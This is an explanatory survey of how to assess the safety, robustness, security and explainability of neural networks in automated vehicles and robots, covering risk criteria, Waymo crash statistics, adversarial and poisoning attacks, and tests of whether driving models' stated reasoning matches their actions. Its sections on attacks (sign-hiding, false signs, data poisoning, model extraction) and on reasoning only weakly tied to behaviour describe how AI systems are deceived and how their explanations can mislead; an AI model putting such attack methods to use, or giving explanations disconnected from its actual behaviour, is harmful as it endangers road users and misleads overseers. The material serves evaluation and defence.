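Under the *as low as reasonably practicable* (ALARP) principle, which comes from British law and applies in nuclear energy and other fields, developers must keep reducing a risk until further reductions would take unreasonable cost or effort. But developers of a neural network can nearly always collect more images. If the next million images would cost $10 million and probably prevent one death, they cannot apply the principle until somebody assigns a monetary value to preventing that death. The manufacturer also bears the cost, while other people bear much of the risk.

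French railway law requires a new system to be *globally at least equivalent* (GALE) to comparable existing ones. "Globally" means that a lower risk to one group can offset a higher risk to another. Suppose a new kind of car cut yearly deaths among its passengers from 80 to 40 but raised deaths among cyclists from 10 to 30. It would meet the GALE criterion because total deaths would fall from 90 to 70, though cyclists might reasonably object to the increased risk they face.

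The US Food and Drug Administration asks whether a new medical device is *substantially equivalent* to one already on the market. Small losses can build up under this principle. If each version of a network is 5% worse than the last, a difference few tests could detect, the tenth update is 63% worse than the original. The principle also requires a comparable predecessor, and the first driverless car had no self-driving one.

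Under *minimum endogenous mortality* (MEM), a new system must not noticeably increase the risk of death for the age group least likely to die naturally. The European railway standard EN 50126 puts that group's natural risk at 2 in 10,000 per year and allows a new system to add 1 in 100,000. Road traffic far exceeds that limit. In 2013, 32,719 people died on US roads, about 1 in 10,000 of the population. A technology that halved road deaths would still fail this criterion, which seems the wrong result.

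The usual proposal is that automated vehicles should be as safe as human drivers, or safer by some multiple. However, the human average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. Teoh and colleagues accept the average as a useful baseline, but say that beating it does not make a deployment "safe". By contrast, Jonathan Adkins, head of GHSA, the association of US state highway safety offices, complained in its *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people expect automated vehicles to be flawless while accepting the deaths that human drivers cause. The RAND Corporation found through modelling that introducing cars only slightly safer than human drivers could prevent more harm than waiting years for much safer ones.

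Parity with human drivers works best as a minimum, because a fleet that kills more people than the drivers it replaces is hard to defend. A fleet that kills fewer may still make errors that its developers could have removed cheaply. ALARP covers those errors, so it makes sense to require both parity and ALARP.

### How many miles it takes

Parity can be tested by driving, at least in principle. In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, calculated how far automated vehicles would have to drive to show it. Human drivers in the United States had caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so the probability of a death per mile was $F = 1.09 \times 10^{-8}$. The failure-free test of a network also works here, with each mile as one demand. For 95% confidence that a fleet is no worse than human drivers, the number of miles without a death must be at least

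$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-F)} \approx \frac{3}{1.09 \times 10^{-8}} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover the required distance. If one person died along the way, whoever was at fault, that distance would rise to about 435 million miles.

Even 275 million miles without a death would show only that the fleet is probably no worse than human drivers. Showing that it is better takes longer. If $\lambda_0$ is the human death rate and $\lambda_1$ the lower rate of the fleet, the distance is

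$$n = \lambda_1\left(\frac{1.645 + 0.842}{\lambda_0 - \lambda_1}\right)^2.$$

The number 1.645 corresponds to 95% confidence, and 0.842 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it exists. For a fleet with 20% fewer deaths, the result is 11 billion miles. For one with 5% fewer, it is 215 billion, because the difference in the denominator is so small. Less severe outcomes are more common and need far fewer miles:

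| To show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than the human one, if none occur | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The fleet's own rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate 20% below the human one | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The death rate for human driving fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, but had risen to about 1.34 by 2022, according to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026). A higher human rate makes the test easier for a machine to pass, and at the 2022 rate, 224 million miles without a death would be enough.

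Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove the cars safe by test driving them before putting them on sale. Ricky Butler and George Finelli had reached a similar conclusion about software in 1993. Their paper, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered failure rates such as the one per billion hours required in aviation. By the formula above, demonstrating that rate takes three billion hours without a failure, or over 300,000 years for a single aircraft. Butler and Finelli also argued that running several independently written programs does not solve the problem, because nobody can test whether the programs fail independently at such low rates.

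Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, also from 1993, asked what a long record without failures says about the future. If an assessor begins with no idea of the failure rate, and treats all rates as equally plausible, then after a time $t_0$ without a failure the probability of surviving a further time $t$ is

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}.$$

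For $t = t_0$ this is one half. A fleet that has driven 275 million miles without a death therefore has only an even chance of driving another 275 million without one. To claim a higher chance, the assessor needs other evidence, such as knowledge of how the system was built. Conservative Bayesian inference tries to use such evidence.

Fleets have grown since 2016. The robotaxi company Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026, including about 100 million in the preceding six months. Driving 11 billion miles would still take more than 50 years at that pace, but Waymo has already far exceeded the distances needed for injuries and crashes.

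### What the crash data show

Teoh and colleagues compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin from 2021 to 2024. Companies had to report even trivial contacts to the federal government, whereas people leave about half of all crashes unreported. The team therefore read the report of every incident involving automated vehicles, removed duplicates and anything other than a crash on a public road under automated control, and kept the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported. Of 736 crashes across all companies, 159 met or might have met that standard. Waymo's driverless cars were involved in 64 of these over about 50 million miles. The human figures came from police-reported crashes over 222 billion miles, excluding freeways, where Waymo did not yet operate without a driver.

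| Crash | Waymo crashes | Rate relative to human drivers | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All police-reportable | 64 | 0.32 | 0.25–0.40 |
| With a non-fatal injury | 14 | 0.19 | 0.11–0.32 |
| Waymo ran into the vehicle ahead | 2 | 0.09 | 0.02–0.37 |
| Another vehicle ran into Waymo from behind | 13 | 0.60 | 0.35–1.03 |
| Involving a cyclist | 3 | 1.19 | 0.38–3.69 |
| Fatal | 0 | 0 | – |

Waymo's overall crash rate was 68% lower than the human rate. The reduction ranged from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco, but in Austin, where Waymo had driven little, its rate was slightly higher than the human rate. It is unclear from the study whether cyclists were better or worse off, because the estimate is based on three crashes and is compatible with anything from a 62% reduction to nearly four times the human rate.

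Waymo's own comparison runs to June 2026 and covers more than five times the mileage. The counts below are calculated from the reductions and the number of crashes avoided, both of which the company publishes. The intervals are approximate and don't include uncertainty in the human benchmark.

| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
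| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |

In this larger record, crashes that injured cyclists were 86% less common than with human drivers (9 instead of 65), and crashes that injured pedestrians were 93% less common (7 instead of 93).

### How far to trust the comparison

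These intervals account only for chance variation. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) points out that dividing crashes by miles does not make a comparison with human drivers valid if the humans drove on different roads or in different conditions.

The human crash rate is the least certain part of the comparison. Waymo puts it at 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, while the IIHS study by Teoh and colleagues found 1.49. For San Francisco, the rates are 6.71 and 1.27. Waymo adds an estimate of unreported injury crashes, which raises the rate by nearly half, and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. The two studies also cover different areas and years. Both find a reduction of about 80% because their rates for Waymo's cars differ too. Waymo counts 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, while the IIHS study counts 0.28 because it left out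 crashes that people would probably not have reported. Even the least favourable combination, Waymo's 0.67 against the IIHS human rate of 1.49, gives a reduction of 55%. It therefore seems secure that Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers, though the exact size of the reduction is uncertain.

It is also easy to confuse crashes per mile with crashed vehicles per mile. In 2022, US police recorded 1.9 crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles, since most crashes involve more than one vehicle. Dividing a fleet's crashes by its own miles gives a crashed-vehicle rate, so comparing it with the 1.9 makes the fleet look about 1.8 times as bad as it is.

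Driverless fleets have a lower share of crashes with injuries partly because many of their cars are empty. About half of the Waymo cars in the IIHS crashes had nobody inside. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) estimated the effect across all operators. Somebody was injured in 65.6% of comparable human crashes and 28.1% of driverless ones, a gap of 37.5 percentage points. When Jang counted only driverless cars with passengers, the injury share was 43.8% and the gap fell to 21.8 points, so empty cars explained about 42% of the original gap. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board, and that crashes with airbag deployment fell by about as much as injuries. This is a good reply, but it concerns how often such crashes happen, not how badly people are hurt in them.

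Slower streets may also improve Waymo's results. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study were on roads with a speed limit of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8% of the human drivers' crashes. Teoh and colleagues could not correct for this because nobody has data on how many miles humans drive at each speed limit.

Waymo's cars are newer than many human-driven cars, but this explains little of why they have fewer injury claims. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles, in which Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than all human-driven cars and 90% fewer than the latest human-driven models. However, the insurer Swiss Re carried out the study together with Waymo. *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments* (Washington,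 2026) reports that an insurers' association still wants credible data on the frequency, severity, causes and repair costs of losses before its members price automated miles differently.

None of this shows how often other companies' vehicles crash. Cruise had 41 police-reportable crashes in driverless operation, but only Waymo publishes the mileage needed to calculate a rate. Jang compared the mix of crash types instead. Single-vehicle crashes and crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path each made up a much smaller share of crashes for driverless cars than for human drivers. In rear-end crashes above a severity threshold, automated cars were hit from behind about eight times as often as they ran into the vehicle ahead. A fleet could show the same pattern and still crash more often per mile than human drivers.

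### Which severities the data can settle

There is now strong evidence that police-reportable crashes, injuries and airbag deployments are less common with Waymo's cars than with human drivers on city streets in the places studied. The evidence for serious injuries is nearly as strong. Even if Waymo had missed ten serious-injury crashes, perhaps because it could not obtain the police reports it uses to classify them, the total would be 13, still far below the expected 58. These totals combine many versions of the software, so they describe the fleet's history better than they describe its latest release.

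It remains unclear whether Waymo's fleet is involved in fewer fatal crashes per mile than human drivers. In the IIHS study, human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes, or about 2.2 per 100 million miles. This is higher than the 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles that Kalra and Paddock used, partly because a crash between two cars counts once for each car. At the IIHS rate, a fleet as safe as human drivers would have had 1.1 fatal crashes on average over Waymo's 50 million miles, and a 33% chance of having none.

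By June 2026 the expected number of fatal crashes at the human rate had grown to about six. To show at 95% confidence that its rate is lower, Waymo would need to have been involved in at most one, because a fleet with the human rate would have two or fewer about 6% of the time. Even if Waymo's true rate were 80% lower, it would have only a two-in-three chance of passing this test. The company says it has not driven far enough to test deaths separately, and it reports them together with serious injuries.

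Waymo has also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replaced one of the human drivers with its own system. The system avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the driver who had to respond. Simulations like these can cover dangerous situations that a fleet rarely encounters, but they only test the system on crashes that people have had, so they cannot include fatal mistakes that no human driver has made.

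## Robustness and security

Robustness concerns how a system handles rare disturbances, such as a smeared lens, and deliberate attempts to deceive its neural network. Security covers deliberate interference as well as the theft of data and network weights. Crash records and random test images mostly show how a system copes with ordinary conditions, because they include few rare disturbances and hardly any attempts at deception.

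### Two meanings of robustness

Avižienis and colleagues call robustness, or dependability with respect to external faults, a *secondary attribute* because it narrows the primary attributes, such as reliability and safety, to one class of faults. A system is robust if its service remains acceptable despite an external fault, whether a speck of dust or a power surge.

In machine learning, robustness usually means that a small change to the input does not change the output. Dong and colleagues describe a network as robust if it gives the same label to every input in a small region around an image. An input in that region that gets a different label is an *adversarial example*, even if nobody produced it on purpose.

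The machine-learning definition of robustness does not require the output to be correct. Dong and colleagues point out that a classifier that answers "dog" to every image is perfectly robust but unreliable. Similarly, a taxiing network that always reported a distance of zero from the centreline would be robust to fog, but the aircraft would soon leave the runway. Dong and colleagues use the term *astuteness* for robustness that also requires the correct label. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a comparison of 229 trained networks, likewise measures resistance to random noise only on images that the network classified correctly before the noise was added, so that a network cannot score well by being "robustly wrong".

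A slight change in the input should sometimes change the output. If the aircraft moves 20 centimetres to the left, the image changes slightly and the estimated distance should change too. A draft standard from ISO/IEC (2025) therefore distinguishes several properties. *Stability* means that the output does not change, and *sensitivity* is about whether it stays within a stated range. *Reachability* is about whether a machine that acts on the network's outputs can reach a particular state, such as being off the pavement. Stability and sensitivity can be tested on separate images, but reachability requires sequences of images.

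### Four measures

Let $f$ be a classifier, $x$ an image with correct label $y$, and $\delta$ a change to the image. The size of the change, $\|\delta\|$, is often the largest change to any single pixel value, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1.

**Smallest perturbation.** This is the distance from the image to the nearest input that the network gets wrong:

$$d(x) = \min\{\|\delta\| : f(x+\delta) \neq y\}$$

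If a search finds a wrong answer at a distance of 0.02, then $d(x)$ is at most 0.02, but it could be smaller.

**Worst-case accuracy.** This is the share of $N$ test images that the network classifies correctly under every change up to a radius $\gamma$:

$$A_{\text{worst}}(\gamma) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} I\{f(x_i+\delta)=y_i \text{ for all } \|\delta\|\le\gamma\}$$

$I$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it does not.

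**Probabilistic robustness.** This is the probability that the network is still correct after a random change:

$$PR(x,\gamma) = P\bigl(f(x+\delta)=y\bigr)$$

The tester has to state the distribution of $\delta$. If all changes within the radius are equally likely, $1-PR$ is the share of the neighbourhood that the network misclassifies.

**Performance drop.** For natural disturbances such as fog, or for a *distribution shift*, in which the inputs differ statistically from the training data, testers compare accuracy in normal and disturbed conditions:

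$$D = A_{\text{normal}} - A_{\text{disturbed}}$$

A small drop does not imply good performance. A network that falls from 60% to 59% in fog drops less than one that falls from 98% to 93%, but the second performs much better in fog.

Worst-case accuracy makes sense only if every point in the neighbourhood has the same correct label. This seems to hold for common image datasets. Dong and colleagues cite a study which found that images of different classes are far enough apart for the radius to be normally three to seven times as large as those used in robustness research.

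### One wrong input in a million

Suppose a network recognises a stop sign, but would get one in a million of the nearby images wrong.

| Measure | Result for this image |
|---|---|
| Smallest perturbation | Distance to the nearest wrong image |
| Worst-case accuracy | 0, because a wrong image exists |
| Probabilistic robustness | 0.999999 |
| Performance drop in fog | Unknown, because fog changes the image too much |

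If random sensor noise is the only disturbance and the camera takes ten images per second, the network can be expected to miss the sign in one image every 28 hours. This is negligible for most purposes, so the probabilistic measure is the useful one.

An attacker who knows the network's weights can use them to find changes that push the output towards an error. The rarity of images that cause errors then offers little protection, so worst-case accuracy is the relevant measure. An attacker who can only try nearby images at random has about a 10% chance of success after 100,000 attempts and 95% after three million. The right measure therefore depends on what the attacker knows and how many attempts they can make.

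Neither measure is enough to assess robustness to weather, because rain and fog don't resemble small, independent changes to pixels. Testers need realistic images of each condition and an estimate of how often it occurs, which the probability of misclassification per input (pmi) takes into account. Even for simple noise, the result depends on the assumed distribution. At a nominal size of 0.1, an ordinary network in PRBench kept 62% of its correct answers under uniform noise but 44% under Gaussian noise.

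### What robustness costs

*Adversarial training* trains a network on images that developers have altered to mislead it. Zhang and colleagues compared this method with others on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The results below are for one network architecture.

| Training | Accuracy | Accuracy under the strongest attack | Probabilistic robustness, radius 0.03 | Probabilistic robustness, radius 0.12 |
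|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.9% | 0% | 97.6% | 47.1% |
| With random noise | 94.2% | 0% | 99.1% | 70.5% |
| Adversarial | 83.8% | 46.3% | 99.6% | 94.9% |

The standard network is almost always correct under slight noise but never under the strongest attack. Adversarial training improves both probabilistic and adversarial robustness. Zhang and colleagues cautiously suggest that methods targeting only probabilistic robustness may be of little practical need.

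That conclusion is less convincing once ordinary accuracy is included. The last two columns cover only images that the network classified correctly without noise. Multiplying them by accuracy gives the approximate share of all images that the network gets right under noise:

| Training | Radius 0.03 | Radius 0.12 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 92.6% | 44.6% |
| With random noise | 93.3% | 66.4% |
| Adversarial | 83.5% | 79.5% |

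Adversarial training makes this network worse when the camera has slight noise and there is no attacker, but it helps when the noise is heavy or somebody is trying to deceive the network. There are also theoretical reasons to expect a trade-off. According to *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), worst-case robustness reduces ordinary performance and can require arbitrarily large amounts of data, while probabilistic robustness has almost none of these drawbacks in some classes of problems.

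### The ISO/IEC 24029 documents

The ISO/IEC 24029 series covers the robustness of neural networks. Part 1 (ISO/IEC, 2021), a technical report, reviews existing methods. Part 2 (ISO/IEC, 2023) covers formal methods, which use mathematical proof. According to Part 2, statistics can demonstrate robustness but not prove it.

Part 3, a draft on statistical methods, defines stability and reachability. According to ISO/IEC, voting on it closed in April 2026, and it was still under development in June. The draft requires developers to describe the intended domain, list the disturbances they expect, and set and justify thresholds before the assessment. They must test disturbances separately where possible and in meaningful combinations. A network passes if its performance drop, its share of failed tests or its estimated probability of violating a property is below the threshold. For adversarial robustness,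 the draft suggests measuring the misclassification rate at a fixed maximum perturbation.

The draft does not set the thresholds, because they depend on the application. Two manufacturers could both call their networks robust after very different tests, so a buyer would need to see the thresholds and the list of disturbances. The draft also says that low entropy, meaning that the network is confident in its answers, suggests greater robustness. However, a classifier that gave every input the same answer with complete confidence would do very well on this measure, even if most of its answers were wrong.

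### Attacks as faults

Avižienis and colleagues define an attack as a malicious external fault. They also recognise malicious faults introduced during development, such as Trojan horses. *Data poisoning*, in which someone contaminates the training data to change what the network learns, is a malicious development fault. It can remain dormant until a particular input activates it.

A manipulated input, such as an altered road sign, is an operational fault from outside the system. It exploits the network's poor response to certain inputs, a vulnerability that is usually a non-malicious development fault. Dirt on a sign might expose the same weakness by accident. Safety engineers would then call the weakness a functional insufficiency and the dirt a triggering condition. Retraining the network may fix both problems, even if separate teams are responsible for safety and security.

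The classical definition of security is harder to apply. Avižienis and colleagues define it as the absence of unauthorised access to, or handling of, the system's state. But someone who misleads a car by altering a road sign needs no access to its computer. Siva Kumar and colleagues list 11 kinds of intentional attack on machine learning, and 7 of them, including data poisoning and manipulated inputs, break no technical rule about access. A system with excellent access control could therefore still be vulnerable to most of these attacks.

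### Data and weights as assets

Siva Kumar and colleagues apply confidentiality, integrity and availability to the data, the algorithm and the model.

| Asset | Integrity | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Nobody adds, removes or relabels images without permission | Outsiders cannot obtain the images or find out whose are included |
| Weights | The network on board is the one that engineers tested | Outsiders cannot copy or reconstruct the network |

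After testing, engineers can check the integrity of the weights fairly easily by comparing a cryptographic checksum of the file on board with that of the tested version. This check doesn't detect poisoning that happened before the tests, because the tested file already contains its effects. In a poisoning example that Siva Kumar and colleagues cite, malicious records made up 8% of a medical dataset and changed the recommended drug dose by about 75% for half of the patients.

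A checksum can show that a recording has not changed since a car made it, but not that the scene was genuine. Anyone can put an object on a public street where a car's camera will record it, and the recording may later become training data. Yang and colleagues' proposal that dataset security carries over unchanged from digital AI is therefore doubtful.

A model's confidentiality can be breached even if nobody copies its files. Siva Kumar and colleagues describe how researchers reconstructed a commercial credit-risk model in under ten minutes from its outputs for 1,150 queries. Losing confidentiality can also weaken robustness, because an attacker with a copy of a vehicle's neural network can look for its errors without touching the vehicle.

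Siva Kumar and colleagues classify manipulated inputs as attacks on integrity, although nobody has modified the data, algorithm or model. The 2004 definition fits better because it covers improper alterations of the system's state, which includes its computations. A false distance in the car's memory could count as such an alteration. However, almost any error could then count as a loss of integrity.

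### Whether security can have a probability

The main argument against expressing security as a probability is that a failure probability depends on an operational profile, which an attacker can ignore. Suppose a network misclassifies only one kind of image, which makes up one in a billion of the images it normally receives. Its pmi is excellent, but an attacker who discovers that kind of image can use it every time. Other people can then copy the attack, so past success rates are a poor guide to future ones.

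One measure of security is the *attack success rate* at a stated budget, which may limit the size of the change to the input, the number of attempts and the attacker's knowledge. *Gandalf the Red* (2025), a study of language models, uses the equivalent *attacker failure rate*. It assumes that attackers' sessions are independent samples from one distribution. This assumption can fail when attackers share methods. For example, if 1 attacker in 100 succeeds and publishes the method, the next 100 may all succeed.

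The result also depends on which attack the testers use. PRBench includes a network trained to reduce its worst losses under random noise. It classified 42% of images correctly under one attack, 33% when the same attack took twice as many steps, and none under a different attack. A low attack success rate may therefore mean only that the attack was weak.

Another approach is to measure the minimum cost of a successful attack. *Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection* (2026) calculates this exactly for systems that detect fraudulent websites, after assigning a cost to each change an attacker could make. The median was 2 units for every type of model, and more accurate models did no better because attackers could still make the same low-cost changes. Doubling the cost of those changes raised the median to 4. For a road vehicle, adding a second sensor that an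 attacker must also deceive might similarly improve security more than using a more accurate network.

The effort needed for a successful attack is hard to establish when nobody can list all possible attacks. *GAUGE* (2026) examines this problem in cryptography, where experts have decades of experience in estimating that effort. The effort required by the best known attack is only an upper limit on true security, and new discoveries can only lower it. For essentially all encryption methods in use, the best provable lower limit is far below the claimed level of security. Perception networks are unlikely to be in a better position.

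A *certified bound* is a proof that no change to the input within a given radius can alter the output, so it covers even unknown attacks within that radius. But Dong and colleagues note that exact methods scale poorly to large networks and inputs. A proof about small pixel changes also does not cover an attacker who puts up a false sign, and it applies only to the images that the developers checked, so a claim about future images still needs statistical evidence.

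These replies make conditional probabilities reasonable. "An attacker with this knowledge and budget succeeds in 3% of attempts" is a useful claim if the testers also state which attacks they tried. Estimating a yearly probability of harm also requires an estimate of how many people will attack, which depends on their motives and cannot be learned by testing the network.

### Tests on production cars

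An attack that often succeeds against a neural network may have little effect on the vehicle that uses it. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites earlier work in which attacks that made a detector miss more than 70% of objects could fail to affect a complete driving system.

Wang, Xie and colleagues tested published sign-hiding attacks on four production car models in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024, presented in February 2025). Of 30 combinations of car, sign and attack, 28 had no effect. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. However, attacks on certain functions of certain cars succeeded every time.

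Part of the explanation is that the cars remember a sign until they have passed it. To hide a sign, an attack must succeed at every moment when the car could detect it, whereas a false sign needs to succeed only once. If an attack has an independent probability $p$ of success at each of $k$ moments, then

$$P(\text{hide}) = p^k, \qquad P(\text{false sign}) = 1-(1-p)^k.$$

For $p = 0.5$ and $k = 10$, an attack succeeds about 0.1% of the time if it tries to hide a sign and 99.9% of the time if it tries to make the car see a false one. Real moments are not independent, but a design that protects against missed signs still makes the car more vulnerable to false ones.

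*T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports a 97% success rate for false signs against production cars, with ten runs per scenario. An attack counted as successful if the car displayed the false sign, whether or not it changed speed. The attacks and cars differed from those in the earlier study, so memory may not explain the whole difference in results.

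### Disturbances on the road

Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026), in *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, measured how disturbances affected the driving of a full-size Volkswagen Passat. They first tested 72 artificial disturbances of camera images and lidar (laser-scanner) data on recordings. In 119 runs along a public street at 20 km/h, they then altered the car's live sensor data with the disturbances that ran fast enough for live use. In the camera tests, one network converted images directly into steering commands.

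| Camera disturbance | Mean squared steering error on recordings | Result on the road |
|---|---|---|
| Snowflakes | 2.66 | Could drive only at the lowest of five severities |
| Raindrops | 0.80 | Finished at the highest severity |
| Blur, as if through glass | 0.23 | Oversteered at the three highest severities |
| High-pass filter | 0.10 | Collided after 96% of the route at the highest severity |

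Snowflakes were the worst disturbance on recordings and were also very harmful on the road. Otherwise, results on recordings were a poor predictor of performance on the road. On recordings, raindrops caused several times as much steering error as blur, but of the two, only blur made the car fail on the road. Recordings do not include the feedback between the car's steering and its next camera image.

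The lidar system, which detected obstacles and planned a path around them, showed a similar mismatch. The car completed its route when points were randomly removed, which reduced detections on recordings to 74% of the original number, but failed under impulse noise, which reduced them only to 96%. Lambertenghi and colleagues saw detections of parked vehicles briefly disappear and reappear during the runs, and suggest that even short gaps can cause a collision or prevent the planner from settling on a path.

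These results come from one street and two driving systems. The tests covered so many disturbances and severities that each combination had few runs, so some individual results may be due to chance. The general mismatch is more convincing because it appeared with both sensors. Lambertenghi and colleagues also retrained the camera network on disturbed images, after which it performed better with real rain, glare and dirt and drove as well as before in normal conditions.

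### Robots and moved cameras

Moving a robot's camera can harm its performance more than changing the lighting. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025), a simulated benchmark for models that turn images and instructions into movements, found the models most vulnerable to changes in the camera's viewpoint and the robot's starting state. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) tested six models on LIBERO-Plus. On average, they completed 95% of tasks when the lighting changed and 58% when the camera moved. Moving the camera changes how an object's position in the image relates to where the arm has to go.

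*Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) tested a physical robot with cameras in unfamiliar positions. On a task involving a headphone stand, a robot trained with several viewpoints succeeded in 5 of 30 attempts, and the paper's training method raised this to 14. The approximate 95% intervals are 7–34% and 30–64%, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. With a laptop lid, which is larger and needs less precise alignment, the new method succeeded in all 30 attempts. A single robustness figure for this robot would therefore be of little use without the task it was measured on.

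Success rates also leave out how the robot moves. *Is Success All You Need?* (2026) proposes measuring smoothness, efficiency and gripper behaviour as well. In one example with a changed camera angle, the robot drops a bowl, picks it up and completes the task. This counts as a success, although the drop would be serious if the bowl contained hot soup.

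## Transparency, explainability and calibrated confidence

Transparency, explainability, interpretability and accountability concern what people can find out about a system's behaviour, whereas reliability, safety and robustness describe the behaviour itself. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth et al., 2021) cites a survey in which 73 of 84 sets of ethical guidelines for AI included transparency, more than any other principle. It is less clear whether transparency makes a system more dependable.

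If two cars run the same braking software but only one records its decisions, they will have the same collisions on the same roads. This suggests that transparency is a condition for knowing whether a car is dependable, not an attribute of its dependability. Máté and colleagues, whose two-pillar model places transparency under assessability, cite a similar view that explanations increase users' trust by making a system more predictable, but do not in themselves improve its dependability.

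One argument for calling transparency an attribute is that it can prevent accidents. For example, if a display shows that the car has not detected a pedestrian, the driver may be able to brake in time. Records also help developers find the causes of failures, which shortens repairs.

These arguments rest on different system boundaries. Explanations don't change the failure rate of the car alone, but if the system includes a driver who acts on them, the display is a component, and testers can measure whether it prevents accidents. Faster repair is also a benefit, but maintainability already covers it. The trust-based definition of dependability requires transparency because trust must be justified, but this again makes transparency a condition for knowing whether the system is dependable.

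### Four terms with shifting meanings

The draft of IEEE 7001 that Winfield and colleagues describe defines transparency as honest information about the causes of a system's behaviour, in a form that suits the recipient. Explainability is the part of transparency that non-experts can use. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023) uses transparency as an umbrella term for traceability, reproducibility and explainability. *From Awareness to Intent* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) uses "interpretability" to mean a system's ability to provide understandable information about its status, manoeuvres and uncertainties, which others would call explainability. The second column of the table follows Máté and colleagues.

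| Term | Meaning | Example | Different usage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | People have access to information about the system | The carmaker publishes how often the car misses pedestrians at night | Umbrella term that includes explainability |
| Explainability | Methods exist for clarifying behaviour | A heat map marks the part of the image that led the car to brake | Whatever non-experts can access |
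| Interpretability | People can make sense of behaviour | A test driver can predict when the car will brake | The system's ability to inform people |
| Accountability | Investigators can link events to a legally responsible person or organisation | Records show who approved the software version | In the 2004 taxonomy, reliable knowledge of who performed an operation |

A car can have transparency, explainability or calibrated confidence without the other two. For example, a maker that publishes a network's two million weights is transparent about them, but hardly anyone could use them to predict when the car will brake.

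### Transparency levels

IEEE 7001 sets levels of transparency for five groups: users, the public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. According to IEEE's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy*, the published standard has five levels for each group. The table gives shortened versions of the draft standard's levels for robots.

| Level | Users | Accident investigators |
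|---|---|---|
| 1 | A manual | A recording of the surroundings before and during an accident |
| 2 | An interactive manual or simulation | A time-stamped log of sensor inputs, user commands and actuator outputs |
| 3 | Answers to "why did you just do that?" | The same log in a standard format, with high-level decisions |
| 4 | Answers to "what would you do if…?" | The reasons for those decisions as well |
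| 5 | Not defined in the draft | Tools for visualising the log |

Winikoff, Thangarajah and Rodriguez (2025), in *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI*, summarise the missing level for users as continuous explanation that adapts to their needs and context.

An assessor checks only whether each feature is present, so a high level means that people have a way to get information, but not that the information is correct or that anybody understands it. The draft also counts a system as compliant if it reaches level 1 for just one group, so a car with a manual and no data recorder could comply. Winfield and colleagues therefore want developers to report the level for each group instead of only claiming compliance.

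### Fidelity and consistency

An explanation has high *fidelity* if it matches what produced the behaviour. Winikoff and colleagues point out that an invented explanation can mislead people and so be worse than none. Developers can generate explanations from the module that makes the decisions, or from its log. If they use a separate model instead, they need to test whether changing the stated reason changes the behaviour.

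Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, ran such a test on four driving models that write out their reasoning before they produce a path. The team changed the reasoning, for example from nudging left around a stopped truck to nudging right, but kept the camera images the same. Since a model can react to any change of wording, they subtracted the effect of a harmless paraphrase:

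$$\Delta = d_{\text{changed meaning}} - d_{\text{paraphrase}}$$

Here $d$ is how far the path moves from the original. If the reversed reason moved it by 0.5 metres and the paraphrase by 0.4 metres, the change in meaning would account for only 0.1 metres. Changing the meaning had a small effect compared with blanking the cameras. That comparison is extreme because blanking removes the whole scene, but a model that followed its own reasoning should also react strongly to a reversed reason. The team also erased objects from the images that the models had named as reasons and let the models start again. They concluded that the stated reasoning was only weakly coupled to the driving.

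Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, had already proposed that such reasoning is a by-product of training and does not cause the plan. Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *CausalDriveBench*, tested 13 models on questions about which objects in a scene affect the car. The best model answered 70.6% correctly, and four did worse than chance. Across models, accuracy on these questions did not correlate significantly with accuracy in predicting paths. This is weaker evidence than the results of editing the reasoning, because with only 13 models, even a correlation of 0.5 would fail to reach significance more than half the time.

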